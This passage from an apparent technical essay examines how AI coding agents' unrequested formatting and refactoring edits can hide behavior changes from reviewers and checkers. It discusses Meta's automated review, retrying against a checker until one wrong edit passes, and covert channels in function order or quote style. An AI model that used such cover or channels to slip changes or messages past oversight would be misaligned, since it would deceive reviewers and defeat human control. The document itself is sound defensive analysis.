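If the agent has already made a separate formatting commit, the team can instead run the formatter on the original code and check that the result is identical to the agent's. Any difference is a reason to reject the commit. An agent that tidied the file by hand will usually fail this check even if it made no mistakes, but the team can easily fix this by using the formatter's output.

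The method works for some refactorings too. Many code editors have a command that renames a variable everywhere it appears, and a reviewer can run that command instead of checking 300 renamed lines. However, Sabino (2016) tested 28 automated refactorings for Java and C and found 119 bugs. Some changed what the program did, while others produced code that didn't compile or blocked safe refactorings. Developers may have fixed many of these bugs since, but it is still worth running the tests after an automated refactoring.

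### Commits that blame skips

Large formatting commits also make Git's `blame` command less useful after the merge. The command shows which commit last changed each line, and developers use it to find out when a bug appeared and who can explain the code. After a reformat, it shows the formatting commit for nearly every line. To avoid this, teams can keep a list of commits for `blame` to skip, and GitHub's blame view can use the same list.

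When `blame` skips a commit, it attributes the lines that commit changed to earlier commits. If the skipped formatting commit also changed "less than" to "less than or equal", a developer investigating the access rule would see the new comparison next to the name of the person who wrote the old one. They might ask the wrong person about it, or conclude that the rule had been that way for years.

The skipped commit is still in the project's history, and a developer can find it by running `blame` without the list. Git also has a setting that marks lines whose last change it skipped. But developers are unlikely to turn the list off unless they already suspect it. A team can prevent most of this problem by listing only commits that it has reproduced by running the formatter, and by reviewing changes to the list as carefully as changes to the code.

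## Does allowing harmless edits make hidden changes easier?

A team that can reproduce a formatting commit with its own tool has little to fear from that commit. But permission to "tidy up as you go" usually also covers renaming, moving and rewriting code, and a reviewer can't regenerate all of that with one command. Some teams might therefore prefer to forbid unrequested edits altogether. The argument for doing so has four premises:

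1. Permission to make harmless edits creates a class of edits that reviewers approve automatically or read lightly.
2. The test for whether an edit belongs to that class is imperfect.
3. The larger the class, the more edits get through that don't belong in it.
4. An agent under pressure to get its change accepted will find the gap in the test.

If all four are true, the permission makes it easier for behavior changes to get through unnoticed.

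### Light review of harmless edits

A team could allow harmless edits and still read every one closely, so the first premise isn't true by definition. But reading 1,200 re-indented lines takes 100 minutes, and avoiding that work is one of the main reasons to have a class of harmless edits.

Meta has automated this kind of light review. Diffs per developer had risen 51% in a year, mostly because of AI agents, and reviewers were getting to fewer of them within a day. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, describe RADAR, a system that can merge low-risk changes without a human reviewer. In one stage, a language model sorts the changes in a diff into categories. The safe categories include "pure formatting changes" and "refactoring without behavioral change". The model can approve a diff only if every change is in a safe category and its confidence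 is at least 8 out of 10. Adams and colleagues consider it an advantage that the model can approve large but trivial refactorings, which simpler checks might flag as risky.

A better objection is that light review may reduce the total number of missed bugs, because software handles the routine diffs and people have more time for the risky ones. RADAR had merged 331,720 diffs. Developers reverted the diffs it reviewed at a third of the rate for other diffs, and the rate of production incidents was one fiftieth as high. However, RADAR selects diffs that it predicts will be safe, so they should cause less trouble whoever reviews them. Developers also have to notice a problem before they revert the diff that caused it, and a loosened access rule can go unnoticed for months. The figures are good evidence that light review hasn't caused many visible failures at Meta, but weaker evidence about hidden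 ones.

### A test that errs on the safe side

An imperfect test for harmless edits won't let hidden changes through if its only mistakes are rejecting harmless edits. *ScratchLens* (2026) compares several ways of judging whether two programs in Scratch, a programming language for beginners, behave the same. Comparing the programs' structure never accepted a pair that behaved differently, but it wrongly rejected 182 equivalent pairs because it treated refactorings as differences.

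A team that permits only reformatting can use a strict test like this, since it rejects few real formatting changes. If the team also permits refactoring, the test will reject many of the edits the team meant to allow. More tolerant methods also make the dangerous mistake of accepting defective programs as equivalent. In the same comparison, the method of running the programs accepted 28 defective ones, and the best of three language models accepted eight.

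A judge that isn't sure could also pass the edit to a person. *Functionally Equivalent or Not?* (2026) recommends allowing the answer "unclear" and measuring how often the answer "equivalent" is wrong. Overall accuracy can be misleading. If 99% of edits are harmless, a judge that approves everything is 99% accurate but catches none of the harmful edits.

The "unclear" answers still leave work for the reviewer. Two of the models tested in ScratchLens returned "unclear" mostly on equivalent pairs (17 equivalent and 2 non-equivalent for one model, 38 and 13 for the other). A reviewer who received these cases would again read mainly harmless code.

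### The kind of edit matters more than the number

Let *n* be the number of permitted edits, *p* the share of them that change behavior, and *m* the share of those changes that go undetected. The expected number of behavior changes that the check misses is *n* × *p* × *m*. With the same check, permitting more edits can't reduce this number, so the third premise is true, though the increase may be tiny.

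Suppose an agent reformats 10,000 files and changes behavior in one out of every 1,000. If a comparison of syntax trees misses one in 1,000 of those changes, the expected number that get through is 0.01. Now suppose that the agent refactors 1,000 programs, at the rates Dristi and Dwyer found for older models. Those models changed behavior in 26% of refactorings, and existing tests missed 22% of the changes. The expected number is then about 57, even though the agent made a tenth as many edits. (The 26% is an average, and the rate ranged from 22% to 32% across the three collections of programs they used.)

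Meta's experience also suggests that a larger class can be safe. It raised RADAR's limit for some automated changes from the safest 25% of diffs to the safest 50%, and Adams and colleagues report no sign of harm. But they give only overall rates of reverts and incidents, without separate figures for before and after Meta raised the limit, so a small increase could have gone unnoticed.

### A hundred attempts against one checker

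An agent that keeps trying until a checker accepts its work could hide a change behind reformatting without intending to deceive anyone. The usual objection to the fourth premise is that agents have no such intent, and nobody has documented one reformatting code to hide another change.

Suppose a checker wrongly accepts 1% of rewrites that change behavior. The chance that it rejects all 100 of 100 independent rewrites of this kind is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one gets through is about 63%. After 300 attempts, that chance is 95%.

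This calculation assumes that failures have no consequences. If a person takes over after the third rejection, the agent gets only three attempts, and the chance falls to 3%. Failures also have consequences at Meta, where RADAR merges diffs from a stored agent task without a human reviewer only if the task has a 60-day record with no production incidents, few reverts and few rejections by people.

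The attempts may not be independent either. If the checker fails completely on 1% of projects and works perfectly on the rest, an agent working on a randomly chosen project has a 1% chance of success, however often it tries. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) models this kind of correlation between repeated checks. But a checker that explains each rejection helps the agent improve its next attempt, which could raise the chance above 63%.

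Repeated attempts also make an acceptance less reliable. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) examines models that generate programs until one passes the tests. The models solve easy tasks within a few attempts, and on the harder tasks that remain, a program that passes is more likely to be incorrect.

Suppose the checker accepts every correct edit and 1% of wrong ones. On an easy task, where half the agent's edits are correct, about 1% of the accepted edits are wrong. On a task where only one edit in 1,000 is correct, 91% of the accepted edits are wrong. Reviewers should therefore be able to see how many attempts came before the accepted one.

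The same thing can happen in training, where a model is rewarded for passing a check and becomes more likely to repeat whatever passed. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) tests checkers on automatically generated wrong answers. A buggy checker for programming tasks accepted 56% of the wrong programs, while a strict version accepted none. These rates depend on how the wrong answers were generated, but they show that fixing a checker before training can close a large gap in what it catches.

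The argument is therefore strong when an agent may refactor freely and retry without penalty, and the team checks its edits with a test suite. It is weak when the agent may only reformat and the team compares syntax trees.

### Cover and covert channels

Harmless edits can make a harmful edit harder to notice. They can also carry a hidden message on their own. If ten functions in a file work equally well in any order, an agent could use their order as a covert channel, choosing one that means something to a person who knows the encoding.

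A perfect equivalence check would catch behavior changes hidden by reformatting, such as the altered access rule. It would not detect a covert channel that uses the order of the ten functions, because every order produces the same behavior.

A free choice among *N* equivalent forms can carry log₂ *N* bits of information, so a choice between two forms can carry one bit. Ten functions can go in 10! = 3,628,800 different orders, so their order can carry about 21.8 bits, which is enough to encode a six-digit passcode. Independent choices add up, so 300 strings that could each have single or double quotes could carry another 300 bits. A canonical form allows only one version, so the choice of form can't carry any information.

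To use such a channel, an agent needs a secret to pass on and a receiver who knows how to read it. For most teams this is a much smaller worry than a wrong comparison in an access rule. It matters more if the agent can read confidential data and can send information out only through code that other people can see.

*Hydan* (El-Khalil and Keromytis, 2004) describes a tool that hides messages in compiled programs. Adding 50 to a number gives the same result as subtracting −50, so the tool can use an addition to stand for 0 and a subtraction for 1. The two instructions sometimes leave different values in the processor's status flags, so the tool first checks that the difference won't affect later instructions. It could hide about one bit in every 110 bits of code. A 210-kilobyte program had room for about 1,470 characters of text.

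The order of functions could carry more. El-Khalil and Keromytis counted an average of 315 functions per program, enough for over 2,000 bits.

The formula gives an upper limit, because some choices look suspicious. When several instructions are equivalent, compilers nearly always use the same one, so a program with many of the others is easy to spot. El-Khalil and Keromytis calculated that keeping the usual mix of instructions would cut Hydan's capacity in OpenBSD programs from one hidden bit in 106 to one in 5,099. An unusual order of functions is harder to spot because the order varies from program to program.

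### The warden who rewrites every message

*On The Limits of Steganography* (Anderson and Petitcolas, 1998) discusses hiding messages inside innocent-looking ones. In a standard version of the problem, two prisoners plan an escape by exchanging letters that a warden reads. A passive warden only looks for hidden messages, while an active warden changes the letters, which can destroy a hidden message even if nobody finds it.

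Anderson and Petitcolas give a wartime-style example of active censorship, in which a censor changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased" in a telegram. The reply was "is father dead or deceased?" They also describe a covert channel in whitespace that Margaret Thatcher apparently used in the 1980s to trace leaked cabinet documents. She had word processors programmed to encode their users' identities in the spaces between words. Retyping a document with ordinary spacing would have removed the mark.

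El-Khalil and Keromytis concede that nothing can protect a Hydan message from someone who randomly changes all the choices that might carry it. A formatter makes similar changes to code.

*Eliminating steganography in internet traffic with active wardens* applies the idea to network traffic, which, unlike a photograph, has formal rules that define what its data means. Los Alamos National Laboratory describes wardens that alter all the traffic passing through them just enough to destroy hidden messages while keeping it acceptable to its users. This approach should also suit source code, because programming languages have defined rules. A team would run the formatter on every commit, including those that nobody suspects.

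A formatter removes a choice only if its output doesn't depend on what the agent chose. Black, for example, treats lists that end with a comma differently, so an agent could encode one bit in each of many lists in a file. Most formatters also leave names, comments and the order of functions unchanged.

A more aggressive warden could sort the functions, but that might break something. Sorting the list of payment approvers, for instance, could send urgent requests to the wrong person. Like the reviewer, the warden needs to know which observers depend on the details.

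### Leaving whitespace out of a size penalty

Developers of coding agents can discourage unnecessary edits in training by giving larger edits lower rewards. They then have to decide whether whitespace changes count toward an edit's size.

Two recent studies exclude formatting when they measure the size of an edit. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) remove comments and formatting before comparing programs. In *CROCODIL*, Zhong, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) run the same formatter on the old and new versions, then remove comments and blank lines. This is a sensible way to measure how much an agent has rewritten, since it keeps a change in line length from being counted as a change in logic.

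In a reward, the exemption can make cover free. Zhong and colleagues calculate an edit's size *D* by adding one to the number of changed characters, adding one to the number of changed lines, and multiplying the results. They then multiply the reward for working code by

1 / (1 + 0.33 × *D*(model) / *D*(developer)),

where *D*(developer) is the size of the edit a human developer made for the same task. Suppose the date fix in the running example changes 20 characters on one line, and the reformat adds 5,000 spaces across the file. The multiplier would be:

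| Agent's edit | Counting whitespace | Ignoring whitespace |
|---|---|---|
| Date fix | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Date fix and altered access rule | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Date fix, altered access rule and reformat | Almost 0 | 0.66 |

If the penalty ignores whitespace, the agent can reformat the whole file without being penalized. Altering the access rule adds little to the penalty in either case, because the edit changes only one character. A size penalty therefore discourages reformatting as cover more than it discourages the harmful edit itself.

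Exempting formatting changes from the penalty is reasonable if reviewers see a diff that leaves them out. If reviewers see the ordinary diff, the agent can add 2,400 lines marked as changed without being penalized. The penalty and the reviewer's display should therefore ignore the same formatting changes, and neither should ignore indentation in Python.

### The case for permission

A ban on every change to stored details would rule out some useful programming techniques, such as caches. Barnett and colleagues also mention lazy initialization, which delays a calculation until somebody needs the result, and lists that move an item to the front after each search so that popular items are quicker to find.

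Codebases also need maintenance. At Meta, over 14% of diffs are for improvements such as refactoring, removing dead code and simplifying complicated functions. If agents aren't allowed to do this work alongside other tasks, somebody has to schedule it separately, and some of it won't get done. The messier code may then make later changes harder to review.

Some unrequested cleanup may help with the task. Tian and colleagues found that patches whose refactorings removed code were more likely to compile and resolve the issue, while patches that restructured methods were less likely to do either. This doesn't show that removing code caused the better results, since agents might remove code mainly on tasks they understand well.

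A model pushed hard to keep its edits small can also leave work unfinished. When Zhong and colleagues trained a small model this way, its edits shrank by about half and its code usually passed more tests than before. But it returned the code unchanged in about 20% of tasks, and when a task required renaming something throughout a function, it often missed some of the replacements.

A small diff can also be harmful. Zhu and colleagues planted bugs in 400 short Python functions. About half of the functions were broken by changing one token, such as an operator or a name, and could be repaired with an equally small edit. A limit on diff size would not have stopped those bugs, and it wouldn't stop an agent from changing the access rule in an otherwise tidy pull request.

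Large edits carry risks, however. Zhu and colleagues had a language model label 530 repairs that passed their tests but changed far more than necessary. It labeled 35% of them as changing the function's outputs, side effects or handling of input data. The repaired functions averaged only about ten lines of code, so a reviewer might catch such changes more easily there than in a long file.

### Five possible rules

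Teams have several options between banning harmless edits and allowing them freely.

| Rule for the agent's edits | What it closes | What it leaves open | Useful work it prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbid: make only the requested change | Cover from unrequested edits | Harm within the requested change | Cleanup during other tasks |
| Separate: put harmless edits in their own pull request | Cover for errors in the fix | Harm within the "harmless" pull request | Cleanup that is hard to split from the fix |
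| Declare: list every harmless edit | Unlisted changes, if someone compares the list with the diff | False descriptions | Very little, apart from the time it takes |
| Canonicalize: put all code into one form | Cover and covert channels that depend on layout | Changes to logic, names and order | Layouts chosen to make code easier to read |
| Prove: accept only edits with a proof of equivalence | Any behavior change that the chosen observer could see | Covert channels and effects on other observers | Harmless edits that are too hard to prove |

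Telling an agent to leave other code alone can reduce unnecessary edits, but not reliably. When Zhu and colleagues asked models to keep as much of the original code as possible, the average amount of unnecessary editing fell by a third, and the models solved slightly more tasks. Zhong and colleagues gave one small model a longer list of things to leave alone and found no consistent effect. A team that wants to forbid unrequested edits therefore needs a tool that rejects them, for example by limiting which files or functions the agent may change.

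One rule is to keep harmless edits and behavior changes in separate pull requests. Tian and colleagues describe single-purpose commits as a best practice that developers often don't follow. The rule works best if a tool checks the supposedly harmless pull request for behavior changes, since splitting alone didn't help reviewers find more bugs in an experiment by di Biase and colleagues.

The rule can be awkward when a fix depends on a refactoring. The agent can usually submit the refactoring first, but the fix then has to wait until the team has reviewed and merged that change, which is a problem if the bug is urgent.

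An agent can declare which of its edits are harmless, but that list is only as reliable as the agent. Barnett and colleagues criticize Eiffel's unenforced advice against side effects for a similar reason. A specific declaration, such as a renaming, is easy to test because a tool can make the same change and compare its result with the agent's. Any difference violates the declaration, even if nobody has worked out what it does.

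Meta applies a version of the canonicalization rule to large mechanical edits. If a program makes the edits by fixed rules, a team can approve the program once, and RADAR then accepts its diffs without a separate AI review. RADAR checks each diff written by a language model, because the model's output can vary. The same distinction applies to a team's formatter and an agent that reformats files without one.

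No method can prove in every case whether two patches behave the same, so *Agentic Code Reasoning* (2026) uses a weaker standard and counts two patches as equivalent if the project's tests give the same results for both. This standard is practical, but it allows any behavior change that the tests miss.

A proof system can also reject edits that look safe. Leino and Nelson describe a procedure that copies a buffer (an area of memory holding data) and uses the copy in place of the original. The contents are identical, but their method rejects the procedure because hidden code elsewhere may still refer to the old buffer. The designer can permit the copy by specifying that only the buffer's contents matter, but the hidden code must then not rely on the buffer staying in the same place.

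A team can combine these rules. In the running example, it could use its formatter to reduce the diff to four marked lines, then forbid unrequested changes in those lines. The reviewer would have to ask why a date fix had changed an access rule, and could reject that change without deciding whether the new rule was better.
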